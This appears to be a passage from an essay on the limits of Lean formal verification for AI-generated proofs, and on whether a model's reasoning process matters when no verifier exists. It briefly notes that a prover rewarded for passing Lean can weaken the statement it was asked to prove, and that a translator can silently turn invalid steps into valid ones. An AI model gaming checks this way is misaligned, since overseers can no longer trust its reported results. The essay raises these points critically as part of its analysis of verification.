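On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers thin out along the number line. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step was valid. Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof himself, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports his warning that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

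We can trust those steps without deciding whether Claude reasons, because the checkers would have accepted the same code from a zombie. Similarly, the user of a sorting program can check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, whoever or whatever wrote the program.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI therefore goes too far in concluding that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. In the week after the announcement, Hindustan Times wrote that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported confirming the statement.

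*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. It gives three plausible Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. Only one is faithful. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set is not empty. The third is trivially true because it requires only that for every point there is a point where the function is at least as high, and that can be the same point. Lean would accept a proof of the third version, although it has nothing to do with maximums. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, a leading automatic system changed the meaning in 19 per cent of its translations.

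A system rewarded for getting proofs past Lean can gain by changing the statement it was asked to prove. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) therefore instructs its model not to weaken the claim or choose definitions that make the claim empty. The instructions add that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", where "sorry" is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Definitions need particular attention. *AIProver* (2026) cites an expert review of Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which found that Claude repaired individual proofs well but wrote definitions poorly.

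People can check a statement without following its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists then checked that the Lean version matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

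### What formal checking does not establish

A Lean proof also doesn't show that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true theorem and asked for a Lean version. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument used the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. Astra used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might think the original argument was sound.

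Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in real research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a written proof about the equations of fluid motion together with a Lean version. One bound claimed in the written proof depends on four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the Lean code requires five. Elsewhere, the two use different arguments to reach different bounds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

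*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in general. The paper's claim is about an automatic method for all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a mathematician checking one translation.

Translation can even hide the errors that a tester wants to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks each step of a student's proof by translating it into Lean. Experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 18 out of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 out of 117 incorrect ones. Often a small mistake stopped the Lean version from compiling, so the software corrected it. If testers used such a system to mark a language model's chain of thought, it could turn invalid steps into valid ones and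 make a zombie look better than it is.

In software verification, too, it is hard to specify what people intend. Engineers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its formal specification, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that they had to revise the specification many times before it matched what they wanted. Ordinary tests give weaker assurance than a proof because they cover only the inputs that someone chose.

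### Whether the process matters without a verifier

No program can check whether a doctor should operate or whether a contract term is unfair. The outcome may take years to appear and even then may not show whether the decision was right. People who use a model for such questions have to use what they already know about it to predict how well it will do on new cases.

Lawrence and Maasch partly accept the objection that good results matter more than theoretical guarantees, and they agree that zombies are good enough for some uses. But test sets cover a limited number of cases, so high scores are less reassuring when cases are rare, conditions change or someone is trying to fool the system. They conclude that many uses that affect safety or fairness, including in medicine and policing, require process validity.

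They conclude too quickly that, because soundness includes validity, any field that needs correctness by an outside standard will need guarantees of validity. Soundness describes a process, and people usually need a correct answer. Once a verifier has confirmed a zombie's answer, it is as correct as a reasoner's. The argument is stronger where there is no verifier, although even there a long record of good results may be enough.

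Melanie Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes. It relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody fully understands, yet it seems to work. Researchers can compare its predictions with shapes measured in the lab, so they have good grounds for trusting it on similar proteins without calling it a reasoner. But Mitchell also says people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems, including in fields where nobody can easily verify the result.

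Sébastien Bubeck thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than qualifying their successes by how they achieved them. That makes sense for his examples, which are mostly from mathematics and science, where other people can check the result. It is less convincing for a decision to send a patient home. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. This position is the most useful for a tester, who can check whether a system follows a named procedure without first settling what counts as reasoning.

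Doleh and Chinnam (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)*, argue that whether a system makes inferences or only matches patterns determines whether its performance will hold up when conditions change, and they mention clinical and legal uses. Their method for measuring the difference is theoretical and still needs testing.

Suppose a hospital tests two models that sort referral letters, and its doctors write urgent cases on a special form. One model recognises the form and the other weighs up the symptoms. Both may get 97 per cent right, but at a hospital without the form, only the second is likely to stay that accurate. Testing them on letters from many hospitals could also reveal this difference, so evidence about how a model reaches its answers matters most when testers can't get a representative sample of the cases it will face.

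Human experts can't provide process validity either. A doctor doesn't apply every rule exactly, and nobody can inspect her brain to see which rules she used. People accept bad arguments when the conclusions are believable, and they misreport what influenced them. If every safety-critical use required exact rule application, nobody would be allowed to practise medicine. Lawrence and Maasch leave human reasoning aside, but a hospital choosing between a doctor and a model has to compare the two.

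Hospitals rely instead on training, examinations, supervised practice, second opinions and the power to remove a doctor's licence. Courts require judges to give reasons, which an appeal court can examine even if they don't describe how the judge actually reached the decision. These measures don't guarantee a valid process, but they catch some errors and encourage care.

The comparison with doctors doesn't show that a model with the same examination score deserves the same trust. We know from long experience which other abilities people who pass a medical examination usually have, but a model that passes may lack some of them. Copies of one model can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital, whereas different doctors make partly different mistakes. Lawrence and Maasch's requirement is still too strict as stated. It would be more defensible to require that a model's users have enough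 evidence, from its record or its process, to predict where it will fail and have someone check those cases.

### Building validity in

Another option is to have software carry out the steps that must be exact, using a tool such as a compiler, solver or proof assistant that can't get them wrong in the way a language model can. Lawrence and Maasch call this "validity by design" and urge developers to use it wherever law, ethics or mathematics requires a valid process. Under their definition, the language model is then only the selector. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a related system that divides the work this way, with a neural component to guide the search and a symbolic one to ensure that the deductions are valid.

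Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini model first translated about a million problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) puts the number of formal statements produced for training at 80 million. AlphaProof then learned by trial and error to find proofs that Lean would accept. For a hard problem, it can also generate variants and train on them before trying the original again. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every proof AlphaProof outputs.

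Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. Newer general-purpose models have done better, but their scores don't guarantee, as AlphaProof's design does, that every step in a completed proof is valid. AlphaProof's network may choose those steps by intuition, recall or luck, but when it fails, it leaves the problem unsolved instead of producing a false proof.

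*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says this completely eliminates hallucinations. That is true of the proof steps but not of the translation into formal language, so AlphaProof could correctly prove a misstated problem. A mistranslated statement can still be useful in training, where any definite claim gives the network something to prove or refute, but the translation of a real problem has to preserve its meaning. Proof search can also help find translation errors. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, was good at finding flawed formal statements in the existing literature.

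In the bakery, the model could turn each staff note into a number to add or subtract, and an ordinary program could keep the total. If the failures on long lists came from the adding, this would remove them. It wouldn't fix the errors on baker's dozens, because the model would still pass 12 to the program instead of 13.

The same limit applies in law and medicine. A program can correctly calculate a dose from a patient's weight or apply a rule that claims expire after six years. But a person or a model still has to decide whether the patient is too frail for the usual dose, or when the claimant should have noticed the damage.
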